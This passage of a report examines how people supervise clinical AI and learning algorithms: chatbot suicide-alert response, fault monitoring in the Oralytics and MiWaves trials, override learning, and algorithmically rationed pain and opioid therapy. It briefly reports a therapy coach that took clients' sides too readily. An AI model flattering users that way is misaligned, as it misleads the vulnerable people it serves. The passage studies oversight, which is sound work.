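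Developers' tests on prepared material give better results. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that, in a set of 1,800 messages, a filter from the health technology company Verily detected 99.0% of the crisis messages, missing 9. It wrongly flagged 7 of the harmless messages, or 0.8%. About half of the messages were crises, far more than in ordinary use. If only 1 in 100 were, the filter would catch 99 crises in 10,000 messages and raise about 79 false alarms, so nearly half of its alerts would be wrong.

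Conversations from outside the company are a fairer test. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) ran the Sona chatbot's classifier on conversations that four clinical experts had labelled for an existing benchmark. The classifier detected all 58 conversations with active suicidal thoughts and raised 2 false alarms in 309 others. The team left out borderline conversations, which are probably the hardest to classify.

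Clinicians disagree about such cases. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) reports that two raters judged whether each of 94 chatbot conversations called for crisis resources, and agreed on 80. Their kappa was 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A claim to detect 99% of crises therefore depends partly on whose judgement counts as correct.

In June, Grow Therapy (2026) announced a study at Stanford that will test whether adding a safety model reduces harmful replies from leading AI models. Psychiatrists will judge the replies. The cases will come from conversations that Grow Therapy's screening sent for human review, so they won't include any crises that the screening missed.

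### Whether anyone answers the alerts

An alert protects a client only if someone acts on it, and Scult and colleagues give no figures on how therapists respond. The alert appears in the therapist's online portal, so if a client writes about suicide on a Friday night, a therapist who next opens the portal on Monday won't see the alert until then.

Alert fatigue is unlikely to be the main problem. The random sample of Ash's conversations might suggest that 1% of the coach's conversations would lead to a justified alert. If that were right and there were as many false alarms, 12,500 therapists would share about 7,000 alerts in ten months. Most would receive one or none, so they would have little practice in handling alerts and no reason to check for them daily.

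Sona has a dedicated crisis team instead. In the second phase of Glasner and colleagues' study, 650 adults used the chatbot, and 172 of them set off 284 alerts within 30 days. Most alerts came from a questionnaire item about suicidal thoughts, and 50 came from conversations. Where the researchers could calculate the delay, a clinician first tried to make contact after 11.5 minutes on average. The team reached only 73 of the 172 people (42%). These were research volunteers who got a call from a stranger, and clients may be more willing to answer their own therapist.

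One participant's first alert got a prompt response, but the participant did not answer calls, emails or texts, so it was unclear how much danger they were in. A month later the participant set off another alert, replied by text and described concrete plans for suicide. The clinician could not reach the emergency contact and asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. Police met the participant, who denied any intent to die and received information about local services.

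Clinicians who answer alerts alongside their ordinary work can be much slower. In *A Digital Approach for Addressing Suicidal Ideation and Behaviors*, youth mental health services received 292 notifications of high suicide risk from a digital tool that was not a chatbot. The services resolved 76% of the notifications, with a median response time of 1.9 days. In the clinical trial described in *Suicide risk and REDCap*, staff followed up 54 of 55 survey alerts and made contact in 69% of cases, but following up alerts was part of the trial's procedure.

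Alerts can also change how psychiatrists spend their time. In a 16-month test of MoodMon, a system that monitors people with mood disorders, alerts led directly or indirectly to 61% of all consultations, according to *A Clinical AI-Based System (MoodMon) for Affective Disorders*. MoodMon's designers withheld repeat alerts for five days to prevent alert fatigue.

Grow Therapy's pause makes a slow response riskier. Of the 99 people in the second phase whom Sona's team never reached, 55 had at least one more conversation with the chatbot. Those conversations gave the software further chances to detect a risk and offer help, though they don't show that the people were safe. A Grow Therapy client whose coach has paused has the number of a crisis line but must wait for someone to reopen the coach. Scult and colleagues accept that clients could turn to a general-purpose chatbot in the meantime.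 They think most clients see the value of a supervised one, but offer only their own experience as evidence.

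## Trial staff watching an algorithm that keeps learning: Oralytics and MiWaves

Grow Therapy changed its coach's software after reviewers found that the coach took clients' sides too readily. In two American clinical trials, Oralytics and MiWaves, by contrast, an algorithm revised its own policy using participants' responses, weekly in Oralytics and daily in MiWaves.

Oralytics encourages toothbrushing in people at risk of dental disease. Between September 2023 and July 2024, 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles used it for 70 days each. They received an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing and an app that showed prompts. MiWaves is an app meant to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25. Between March and May 2024, 122 people in that age group used it for 30 days each.

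Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send each participant a prompt. Other software picked the content at random from a prepared stock, so a bad decision by the algorithm meant one reminder too many or too few. That is far less dangerous than a wrong diagnosis or a missed suicidal message.

### How the algorithm learns

Both trials used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, gets a score (the reward) for each result, and learns to choose the actions that score well more often. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked in Oralytics.

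For each participant, the algorithm used four inputs: whether it was morning or evening, how long they had brushed over the past week, how often they had received prompts that week, and whether they had opened the app the day before. The weekly averages gave more weight to recent sessions, with each session counting 13/14 as much as the one after it.

From these facts the algorithm predicted the benefit of a prompt, meaning the difference in reward between sending one and not sending one. The reward was the number of seconds of brushing, minus a penalty for prompting someone who had already received many prompts. Without the penalty, the algorithm might have gained a few seconds today by wearing out the participant's patience. The prediction is a weighted sum:

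benefit = *β*₁ × evening + *β*₂ × recent brushing + *β*₃ × recent prompts + *β*₄ × opened app + *β*₅

The algorithm stored each weight as an estimate with a margin of uncertainty. Every Sunday it updated both using all participants' data so far. If people who had opened the app brushed longer with a prompt than without one, *β*₄ rose and its uncertainty shrank.

All Oralytics participants shared the same weights because the algorithm could have learned very little from one person's data. Its designers assumed that brushing times varied by about 62 seconds from session to session for reasons the model could not explain. With that much noise, estimating the average benefit of a prompt with a standard error of 5 seconds takes about 310 sessions with a prompt and 310 without, but each participant had only 140 decision points. MiWaves combined shared weights with an adjustment for each person.

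The algorithm then had to turn an uncertain prediction into a decision. A standard method, Thompson sampling, sends a prompt with a probability equal to the chance that it helps. Both trials used a smoothed version. The probability of sending a prompt is the average of *ρ*(*x*) over all plausible values *x* of the benefit, where

*ρ*(*x*) = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + *c* e^(−*bx*))^*k*

This curve rises from 0.2, when a prompt would clearly do harm, to 0.8, when it would clearly help. The constants *b*, *c* and *k* set its shape. The curve is smooth so that a repeat of the trial would produce similar probabilities.

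The limits of 0.2 and 0.8 on the probability of sending a prompt are there for the research. If the algorithm always sent a prompt in some situation, researchers would have no sessions without one for comparison, and the algorithm would stop receiving data that could show it was wrong. But over 140 decision points, a participant whom prompts never help would on average still get at least 28, and one whom they always help would on average miss at least 28.

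### One decision in numbers

This example is set on an evening late in the first week, before the algorithm's first update. The participant has brushed for about 28 seconds a session and received prompts at 20% of recent decision points, and they opened the app the day before. The trial used the starting weights below.

| Fact | Value | Best guess for the weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
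| Evening | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Recent brushing, on a scale from −1 to 1 | −0.7 | 0 | 33 |
| Recent prompts, on a scale from −1 to 1 | −0.6 | 0 | 35 |
| Opened the app yesterday | 1 | 53 | 56 |
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 17 |

Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives an expected benefit of 53 seconds. The standard deviation is √(12² + (0.7 × 33)² + (0.6 × 35)² + 56² + 17²), or about 67 seconds. A prompt therefore has about a 78% chance of helping.

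The last step is simpler if we assume that *c* and *k* are 1 and *b* is large, so the curve jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 where the benefit is zero. The probability of sending a prompt is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.78, or about 0.67, though the trial's own curve would give a somewhat different figure. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and sends the prompt if the number is below 0.67.

If the participant had not opened the app, the expected benefit of a prompt would be zero, and the algorithm would send one with a probability of 0.5. If later data showed that prompts reduced brushing by 20 seconds among such participants, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the probability would fall to 0.21, just above the lower bound.

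### Severity levels and fallbacks

The supervision was human-on-the-loop, meaning that people monitored the algorithms but did not approve individual prompts. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard for trial staff and automatic emails to the engineers. The Oralytics and MiWaves teams both sorted possible faults into three levels.

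| Level | What it covers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Faults that spoil participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, such as far too many prompts | Immediate email, a prominent place on the dashboard and urgent repair |
| Yellow | Faults that stop the algorithm from learning or personalising, such as missing data | The same warnings, but more time for the repair |
| Green | Anything that researchers must allow for when they analyse the results | A record of the time, the people affected and the repair |

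Yellow faults can wait because a fallback takes over. Every morning, the Oralytics algorithm planned all of a participant's prompts for the next 70 days and sent the plan to the phone. For that day's prompts, it used current data. For the rest of the first two weeks, it assumed that brushing would stay the same and that the participant would not open the app. After that, it set the probability of sending a prompt to 0.5 at every decision point. If the algorithm crashed, the phone followed the last plan it had received.

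If the algorithm was running but could not build a proper plan, it used a probability of 0.5 throughout. If incoming data were missing or garbled, it stored them but did not learn from them. MiWaves had no stored plan. When its algorithm did not respond, the program that coordinated the system sent prompts with a probability of 0.5. When an update failed, the algorithm kept its previous policy.

Deciding by coin toss whether to send a toothbrushing reminder is a reasonable fallback, though it isn't quite neutral. In Oralytics, half of participants' weekly average prompt rates fell between 20% and 45% of decision points, so a probability of 0.5 meant more prompts than usual for most people. A coin toss would be harder to defend where an algorithm allocates a therapist's time, as in a trial of chronic pain therapy.

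The two teams divided the checking differently between people and software. Oralytics staff checked the dashboard every day for the number of prompts each participant was getting, and contacted the engineers if it was too high or too low (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024, *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*). The MiWaves team had more time to prepare and automated this check. It also listed more than 60 kinds of yellow fault, compared with six for Oralytics.

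Trella and colleagues report that neither trial detected an unreasonable number of prompts, which is surprising for MiWaves. Its software was meant to raise a red alarm if, over seven days, a participant received prompts at more than 80% of decision points or went without at more than 80%. With 14 decision points a week, that means 12 or more prompts, or 2 or fewer. Even if the probability of a prompt had always been 0.5, this would happen by chance in about 1.3% of weeks, or about six times among 122 participants with four full weeks each. Probabilities further from 0.5 would produce more alarms. Perhaps the team didn't count alarms that turned out to be chance, or perhaps the check didn't run as listed. The team could have found out whether the alarm worked by simulating a week of excessive prompts in a test account.

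### What went wrong and who noticed

| Fault | Who or what noticed | Effect on participants |
|---|---|---|
| Oralytics algorithm crashed, twice | Automatic check | Prompts came from the stored plan |
| Oralytics algorithm lost its database connection, three times | Automatic check | Prompts came at random, with a probability of 0.5 |
| Oralytics app data were missing or garbled, for two participants | Automatic check | The algorithm did not learn from those days |
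| Some Oralytics participants received blank plans | Staff looking at the dashboard | No prompts until the repair |
| MiWaves computer ran short of memory, twice before the team added an alarm and once after | Monitoring system | Programs crashed, which could stop prompts |
| MiWaves algorithm mixed up participants | Not reported | Some got decisions meant for someone else |

The Oralytics crashes affected 23 participants on two days in November 2023 and 24 on two days in January 2024. Together with the database and app-data faults, they affected about 109 of 5,530 participant-days, or 2%. The stored plan covered 94 of the affected participant-days. Engineers restarted the database after each lost connection but had not found the cause when they wrote up the trial.

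One of the app-data faults arose because the algorithm sent more requests for data as more participants joined. Once the requests exceeded a limit, the coordinating program stopped responding to them. An automatic email alerted the engineers, who found a way to reduce the number of requests. A test with ten people would probably not have revealed this fault.

The blank plans are the best evidence for having staff monitor the dashboard. Staff noticed that only a small fraction of participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm had made its plans correctly, but the coordinating program had not waited long enough to collect them all and had sent empty ones to some phones. Checking only the algorithm's output would therefore have missed the fault. The stored plan did not help, presumably because the phone treated the blank plan as the latest one. Engineers fixed the fault on the next business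 day.

The team classed this fault as green, although some participants got no prompts. The rating made sense for the algorithm's engineers, who only had to record a problem in someone else's program. But the fault was worse for participants than the yellow faults, during which people still got prompts from a fallback.

Trella and colleagues had to leave 7 of the 79 Oralytics participants out of their analysis because an engineering problem caused the system to save those participants' data incorrectly. Neither of the two papers on monitoring mentions this larger loss. Losing 9% of the participants damages the value of the data, and such damage is part of the definition of a red fault. If the algorithm used the incorrect records in its weekly updates, they may also have affected the other 72 participants' prompts.

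As with the therapy chatbots, a list of faults found doesn't give a detection rate. Software can easily detect a crash because the program stops responding. Faults are harder to detect when every program keeps running and every number looks plausible, as in the MiWaves mix-up.

### Whether "yellow" was right for the mix-up

On the first day of MiWaves, staff discovered that some participants had enrolled fraudulently and removed them. The algorithm received no record of the removals and still counted these people as active. Because its list of participants no longer matched the trial's, it gave participants decisions it had made for others. Within a day, the engineers added a signal showing who was still in the trial and restarted the algorithm.

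Trella and colleagues classed this as yellow, a fault in the algorithm's ability to personalise. The choice is defensible judging only by the likely harm. A participant may have received a general message about cannabis, or missed one, because of someone else's answers. The number of prompts would have stayed normal, and the fault lasted about a day out of 30.

But yellow faults are less urgent only because a fallback protects participants, and here no fallback could start because every program seemed to be working. The mix-up could also have corrupted the data. To learn from a prompt, the algorithm needs the situation in which it made the decision and the probability it used. If it pairs A's response with B's situation, it learns something false and applies it to other participants through the shared weights.

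Red would have been the better level, at least until the engineers knew how many people the fault had affected and whether any wrong records had entered an update. The automatic checks would not have triggered a red alert, because when the system swaps two participants' decisions, each participant can still have a sensible number of prompts and a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. To catch the swap, software would have to compare the identity on each request with the identity on the reply. In a system that sets drug doses, the same fault could put a patient in hospital.

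### Running as designed and doing patients good

Monitoring of this kind checks whether the algorithm runs as designed, which includes getting its data, staying within its bounds and reaching the right phone. It does not check whether the prompts help patients. A participant brushing less after every prompt would not have triggered an alarm for any of the faults listed for either trial. Trella and colleagues write that researchers can validate an algorithm that learns during a trial only after the trial ends.

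After Oralytics ended, Trella and colleagues tested whether chance could explain what the algorithm appeared to have learned. They built a simulation from the 72 participants' data and chose 16 situations, such as an evening with a poor brusher who had received few prompts. For each situation, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts set to have no effect in that situation. If the real algorithm's estimate differed clearly from the simulated ones, chance was unlikely to explain it.

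In some situations, the algorithm learned whether prompts helped. It learned that they helped poor brushers in the evening if those people had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It also learned that prompts did not help people in the morning if they brushed for about 100 seconds, had received prompts at 45% of decision points and had opened the app. The designers' starting weights had instead predicted a benefit of 53 seconds for this second group.

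The third situation was a morning when a participant who brushed poorly had received several prompts and had not opened the app. The estimated benefit of a prompt in this situation rose during the trial, but the simulations produced similar rises by chance. A supervisor watching the estimate on a dashboard could easily have mistaken the rise for a real effect.

These tests show that the algorithm found some differences in brushing time. The simulation could not reveal harm from prompts, because the researchers built it to assume that a prompt never makes anyone brush less. The choice of learning method seems to have mattered little in the simulation, where brushing time averaged 69.7 seconds with shared weights and 69.4 seconds when the algorithm learned about each person separately.

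Brushing is only an indirect measure of dental health. The toothbrush recorded no brushing at 48% of decision points, though some of these gaps may be lost data, since the brush had no memory and could lose a session if its owner did not dock it properly. In MiWaves, the reward was a score from 0 to 3 for using the app and its suggestions, on the assumption that people who engage more will use less cannabis. If that is false, the algorithm could work as designed and earn higher scores every week without changing cannabis use.

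Everyone in both trials had the app, so neither had a comparison group. Because each algorithm sent prompts at random within set limits, researchers can still compare decision points with and without a prompt. The Oralytics team left this comparison, its main analysis, to later work and planned a randomised controlled trial for 2025.

### Rules for building such systems

Some of the same researchers have since written guidance based on their experience. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three phases: designing the algorithm and trying it on simulated patients, connecting and testing the whole system before it goes live, and analysing the data afterwards. Most of the paper's six recommendations address faults like those above.

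They advise running programs separately so that a failure in one cannot crash another. The MiWaves algorithm and the program that delivered its prompts both crashed because they ran on one machine and shared its memory. They also recommend fallbacks and a monitoring system, with stress tests to check whether the monitoring system catches failures.

Other recommendations are that the system log every input, decision, random number and update, and that it keep the data the algorithm used at the time, even if better data arrive later. In HeartSteps, an earlier trial that encouraged physical activity, the algorithm filled in estimated step counts when real ones were late. The real counts later overwrote the estimates, so nobody could reconstruct why the algorithm had made some of its decisions. A supervisor investigating a complaint would face the same problem if the original data had been overwritten.

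Ghosh and colleagues also recommend that the algorithm run by rules fixed in advance, without manual changes during the trial. Trials usually forbid such changes because other scientists need to know exactly what treatment participants received. Staff who think a participant is getting too many prompts therefore cannot lower the rate themselves and must rely on limits and fallbacks set before the trial began.

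The team can still repair the software during a trial if it records the changes. When the MiWaves engineers found that the algorithm was sometimes wrong about the time of day, they corrected the code mid-trial and gave it a new version number, so every later decision could be traced to the right version. No such record covers the commercial devices these systems depend on. A maker of fitness trackers can change how it counts steps without telling anyone, and the algorithm will then learn from step counts that are not comparable with earlier ones.

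### Learning from clinicians' overrides

Outside trials, clinicians often reject software's advice. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found they override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. Singh and colleagues, who work at the company Altitude, propose that clinical AI should learn from these overrides. They developed the idea while running such a system and say that tests of its predictions are under way.

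Clinicians override advice for several reasons, and each calls for a different response. If the clinician knows something that isn't in the record, like Ruth's blister, the system needs more data. If the clinician has the same facts and disagrees, the advice itself may need to change. If a clinic rule forbids the action, the system should learn the rule. If the clinician had no time, the system shouldn't learn anything from the override. If the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to follow good advice, the clinician needs help. Clinicians rarely state their reasons, so software has to infer them from what the clinician did instead and from how colleagues responded to similar advice.

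Singh and colleagues are most concerned about clinicians' lack of confidence. For example, the system might recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission in heart failure by about 26%. If 35 of 50 clinicians refer the patient to a cardiologist because they have never started anyone on the drug, a system that counts votes will count those referrals against the drug and stop recommending it. They call this suppression bias.

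Their remedy is to weight each clinician's response by *β*₀ + *β*₁*κ*, where *κ* is an estimate of the clinician's skill in that field, from 0 to 1. How well this works depends on the constants. Suppose the responses are counted as a simple weighted vote with *β*₁ = 1, and the 35 have a skill of 0.2 while the other 15 have a skill of 0.9. The drug then wins by 15 to 10.5 if *β*₀ is 0.1, but loses by 24.5 to 21 if *β*₀ is 0.5.

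The estimate of skill is a weak point because it depends on how well the system can predict the clinician's choices. A clinician who is right when the system is wrong may therefore look unskilled and lose influence. Singh and colleagues would guard against this by checking the trained system against patients' outcomes. That check needs careful statistics, because a patient who went to hospital after an override might have gone anyway. Some patients also get their later care elsewhere, so their later outcomes are missing from the data.

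A learning system can also pick up its supervisors' mistakes. The doctors who oversaw g-AMIE made more of its diagnoses worse than better, so a system that learned from their edits would have learned more errors than corrections. Such a system could also treat the faulty drafts that doctors approved in Biro's experiment as good ones. Singh and colleagues give a similar example of a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought.

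Weighting clinicians' input by skill can make a shared mistake worse. If experienced clinicians undertreat patients from a minority group, the system will give their decisions more weight and copy the undertreatment. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their design has no safeguard against this yet and say it needs one before wide use.

Such a mistake can also become permanent. Once the system stops showing a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept or reject it, so no new data arrive to correct the error. Meanwhile, a low override rate makes the system look successful. Oralytics avoided this problem with its lower bound, which kept the algorithm sending some prompts even where it predicted no benefit, but a clinic can't recommend heart drugs at random one time in five. Singh and colleagues suggest testing low-ranked recommendations on set-aside cases, comparing the system's advice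 with medical guidelines, and tracking what it has stopped recommending.

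## Chronic pain therapy in which an algorithm allots the therapist's time

The algorithms in Oralytics and MiWaves chose when to send prompts, which cost almost nothing to send. John Piette of the University of Michigan and his colleagues used a learning algorithm to allot the time of trained therapists, which is much scarcer. Their trial ran from July 2017 to April 2020 and enrolled 278 patients with chronic back pain from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) health system. JAMA Internal Medicine published the results in 2022.

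The trial offered everyone ten weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. For pain, this therapy teaches skills such as relaxation, pacing and questioning the belief that movement is dangerous. It avoids the risks of opioids, but therapists are in short supply. The trial's protocol, *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016), cites a survey in which half of VA facilities had no psychological services for pain.

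The comparison group was offered ten 45-minute calls with a therapist. Patients in the other group answered a short automated call every day about their mood, pain, sleep and step count. Each week the algorithm used these answers to choose a 45-minute therapist call, a 15-minute call or a recorded session for each patient.

Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good as standard* (2022) explains that the recorded session included a therapist's spoken feedback on that patient's reports, although University of Michigan's *AI could help patients with chronic pain avoid opioids* calls the session "fully automated". The protocol planned two to five minutes of this feedback, and patients could leave a question for the therapist to answer. A therapist was therefore supposed to look at the patient's data even in weeks without a conversation.

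### What the algorithm was rewarded for

The protocol used step counts as the algorithm's only reward, because a pedometer measures them objectively and the therapy aims to get people moving. In the trial, the reward also included how much the pain interfered with the patient's life. The algorithm predicted this reward for each of the three session types, using the patient's own record and those of similar patients.

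The algorithm also had to save therapist time. The protocol's stated goal was the greatest total improvement in functioning, with each patient kept on the least intensive session type that would achieve it. The protocol gives no formula for how much improvement an hour of therapy must bring to be worth the time, so it is unclear whether the algorithm replaces a long call only when it expects a shorter session to work as well, or also accepts slightly worse results for some patients to save hours. The team seems to have been ready for a small loss on average, since its simulations before the trial predicted 93% of the usual gain in physical activity for 44% of the therapist time.

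The invented case of Frank, a 64-year-old veteran, shows how the weekly choices might go. Like everyone in his group, he gets a long call in week 1. Each week, his walking goal is 10% above his average from the week before.

| Choice for | Frank's reports from the previous week | Session chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | 3,300 steps a day, pain interference 5 out of 10 | 15-minute call |
| Week 3 | 3,700 steps a day, interference 4 | Recorded session |
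| Week 4 | 2,800 steps a day, interference 7 | 45-minute call |

During week 3 Frank's wife went into hospital, and he stopped walking and slept badly. The recorded session he heard that week contained praise for his earlier progress. The algorithm responded sensibly the following Monday, but it could do so only after his numbers had fallen. A therapist who phoned him in week 3 might have heard about his wife.

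Frank's numbers fell, which the algorithm could detect. If he had kept walking while becoming depressed, it might have counted him as a success, because its score included neither mood nor sleep. His therapist could still have noticed the change when preparing the next message.

### Results, and the two figures for therapist time

The main outcome was the Roland Morris Disability Questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, where higher scores mean worse disability. The researchers wanted to show that the algorithm's group did no more than 2 points worse than the comparison group, the margin set in the protocol. According to the trial's abstract, reprinted by Neuroscience News, the algorithm's group scored 0.72 points better at three months. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.06 points better to 0.62 worse, so even its unfavourable end was well within the margin. At six months the difference was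 1.24 points.

| Result | Algorithm's group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically meaningful improvement in disability at six months | 37% | 19% |
| Clinically meaningful improvement in pain intensity at six months | 29% | 17% |
| Completed all ten weeks | 82% | 57% |

The six-month results are encouraging but less certain than the three-month comparison. The researchers counted an improvement of 30% as clinically meaningful, and a cut-off like that can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in the percentage of patients who count as improved. The abstract reports no significant differences in the secondary outcomes, including pain intensity. The completion rates aren't quite comparable, because a patient can finish a recorded session more easily than a 45-minute appointment. Still, a program has a real advantage if more patients finish it.

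Reports put the therapist time at either "less than half" of the usual amount or 30% of it. Both figures come from the paper: the first is in the abstract, and the second is in the article's text, which Healio quotes. The article explains that the 30% follows from the mix of session types, compared with a full program of weekly 45-minute calls. Ten such calls take 450 minutes, so 30% is 135 minutes per patient. One long call, six short calls and three recorded sessions would add up to that total.

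The 30% is therefore the better figure for scheduled sessions, but the saving in practice was probably smaller. Many comparison patients did not finish, so their therapists spent less than 450 minutes on each of them. If comparison patients attended seven calls on average, for example, 135 minutes would be 43% of the therapist time they used. The 30% may also leave out the time therapists spent reading reports and recording messages, because it is based on session types. In the university's announcement, Piette claimed that clinics could treat twice as many patients with the same staff, while a 70% saving would allow more than three times as many.

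### Whether therapists could overrule the algorithm

In this trial, the algorithm decided when the therapist would speak to the patient, and those conversations were the therapist's best chance to notice that the algorithm had chosen badly. A doctor who reviews an AI-written message, by contrast, can reject it.

Under the protocol, therapists received the algorithm's list on Monday morning and had a final schedule by noon. The protocol calls the items "recommendations", which suggests that a therapist could refuse one, but it describes no procedure for an override. The length of every session was to be checked against the algorithm's assignment, with a tolerance of 15%, and therapists who departed from their assignments were to receive corrective feedback. A call assigned 15 minutes would exceed the tolerance after about 17 minutes, even if the patient had just mentioned something worrying.

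The trial departed from its protocol in other ways, such as shortening the long calls from an hour to 45 minutes, so therapists may have had more freedom than the protocol allowed. The protocol did not call for counting overrides, and the abstract does not report a count. If therapists changed many of the algorithm's choices, they deserve some of the credit for the results. The trial may also have involved very few therapists, since the protocol assigned one at each of the two sites to treat both groups and included plans to interview two therapists in all.

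Most of the planned protection came from fixed rules and cautious defaults. A panel of pain and therapy experts would meet before the trial and every three months after that, and could limit the algorithm's choices. One possible limit in the protocol would give two long calls to any patient whose activity had dropped by more than 20% two weeks in a row. Frank's 24% drop would not have triggered this limit in the first week.

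Missing reports would also lead the algorithm to allot more therapy. A patient who reported almost nothing could get a long call every week, like patients in the comparison group. The algorithm would treat implausible jumps in step counts as missing data, which would have the same effect. If a patient missed more than half of the daily calls in two weeks, research staff would phone to find out why. These are good defaults, because a patient who is getting worse may well stop answering. Healio reports that the algorithm had the data it needed for 94% of its decisions.

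These rules include no procedure for escalating a crisis. The protocol describes no way for a report of low mood to reach a clinician the same day, and a patient in a recorded session has nobody to tell. The researchers reduced this risk mainly by selecting patients. They excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, psychosis or a substance use disorder, according to MedPath's *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, a copy of the trial's registration.

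The protocol also reserved an hour every week for each patient in the algorithm's group, whichever session type the algorithm chose, so Frank's therapist was free if he suddenly needed a long call. A clinic that used the saved time to double its number of patients would fill that hour, and Frank would have to wait or take another patient's slot.

### Average results and rare deterioration

The trial supports the claim that a group of fairly stable patients did as well on average when the algorithm shortened many of their sessions and could lengthen them again, but it does not show that patients with chronic pain in general can safely have less contact with a therapist.

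The average result can favour the algorithm even if a few patients are harmed. The trial had 278 patients, split 1.4 to 1 between the algorithm's group and the comparison group, so about 162 were in the algorithm's group. If 8 of them became 10 points more disabled than they would have been with ordinary therapy, and the other 154 did 1.28 points better, the average difference would be 0.72 points in the algorithm's favour. The trial gives no reason to think this happened, but its main result cannot rule it out. Nor can the percentages for meaningful improvement, because they don't show how many of the remaining 63% got worse.

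Serious events such as suicide attempts are rarer still, so, as with Therabot, researchers would need thousands of patients to find out whether less human contact made them more likely. The abstract gives no adverse event figures for either group.

The trial also cannot show that the algorithm chose well. Patients assigned to the algorithm had daily phone calls, recorded feedback and shorter sessions, which the comparison group did not. Perhaps the daily calls kept people walking and any reasonable schedule would have worked. To test the algorithm itself, researchers would have to give two groups the same number of therapist minutes and let the algorithm allot them in one group and the therapist in the other.

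### An algorithm that rationed calls about opioids

Piette's team has since used the same approach with patients for whom a mistake could be more dangerous. *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* (Piette, 2023) describes PowerED, a 12-week program for people who had gone to an emergency department in pain and had recently misused opioid painkillers. Each week the algorithm chose a short automated call, a longer automated call or a 20-minute conversation with a counsellor. If it expected an automated call to reduce risk as much as a counsellor would, it chose the automated call.

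At first, PowerED was equally likely to choose any of the three options. Counsellors made 33.5% of the calls in the first five weeks and 16.4% after 125 weeks. Patients' risk scores improved more as the program gained experience, most clearly among those who started with the highest risk.

The algorithm allotted therapists' time for all 228 patients in the analysis, so there was no comparison group whose counsellors decided whom to call. Later patients may also have differed from earlier ones, especially since the researchers had to recruit by phone during the pandemic.

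The score depended on what patients chose to report. It ran from 1 (best) to 7 and combined answers to three questions, about taking more than the prescribed amount, taking other people's pills, and using opioids for problems such as poor sleep or stress. Patients who reported taking no opioid pills that week got a 1. Someone who hid their use would therefore look safe and become less likely to hear from a counsellor, who might have been able to get them to disclose it.

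PowerED was also less cautious than the pain trial's protocol when patients stopped responding. If a patient answered no calls for a week, it based their score on the latest week with data. A patient who had one good week, relapsed and stopped answering would keep the good week's score. It would be safer to have a counsellor phone anyone who stops responding. The researchers limited the danger by excluding people with moderate or severe opioid use disorder or an immediate risk of self-harm.

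### How much human contact patients need

More recent evidence suggests that many patients do well with little therapist time and so may not need an algorithm to allot it. Harvard Health's *Self-directed cognitive behavioral therapy may help alleviate chronic pain* describes a trial, published in JAMA in August 2026, of 764 veterans from nine VA health systems who had long-standing muscle, bone or joint pain. Half had 4 to 11 weekly sessions with a clinician, while the rest worked through an 11-week program largely by themselves. ReachMD adds that coaches sent each patient in the self-directed group a personal recorded message every week, based on the patient's automated phone reports.

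This self-directed program was close to giving everyone the lightest of Piette's three options, and it worked slightly better than the clinicians' sessions. After four months, the average score for how much pain interfered with patients' lives was 5.26 in the self-directed group and 6.23 in the clinician-led group (higher is worse), according to RheumNow. The difference persisted at one year. The daily reports and recorded feedback may therefore explain much of Piette's result, although the two trials enrolled different patients. The self-directed patients also still had coaches who followed their progress and sent them messages.

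Other studies give less support for reducing contact. ReachMD also reports on a trial with more than 2,300 participants in which patients in a program with health coaches were 1.2 times as likely to benefit, by the main measure, as those who took painTRAINER, an online course. The trial's abstract, like that of Piette's trial, does not describe adverse events. A small pilot, *Therapist-supported versus self-guided digital CBT for chronic pain with neurodevelopmental traits*, detected no difference between patients supported by a therapist and those who worked alone, but its estimates were too imprecise to show that the two approaches were equally effective.

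## Insulin dosing: clinicians set the limits and families watch

Piette's pain algorithm made one choice a week for each patient, so a therapist could review the data before the next session. An automated insulin pump makes a dosing decision every few minutes, and a series of bad ones can leave a patient unconscious by morning. Clinicians supervise these pumps mainly by choosing settings in advance, and patients and relatives handle problems between clinic visits.

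Insulin is a hormone that helps the body move sugar (glucose) out of the blood. People with type 1 diabetes make almost none and must take it, and many people with type 2 eventually need it too. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to seizures, loss of consciousness and death. Too little can lead to ketoacidosis, the condition that most doctors in Biro's experiment missed in a drafted message. The usual target is a glucose level between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), or 3.9 to 10.0 millimoles per litre.

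### A new dose every five minutes

A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes. An algorithm estimates where the level is heading and tells the pump how much insulin to give. Tandem's Control-IQ software uses current and predicted readings and can give extra insulin when needed, according to the FDA notice *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G can stop delivery when glucose falls below a threshold or when the software predicts that it will, according to PlainRecalls, a website that copies FDA records. Nobody approves these doses, so the supervision is human-on-the-loop, meaning that people monitor the system and can intervene.

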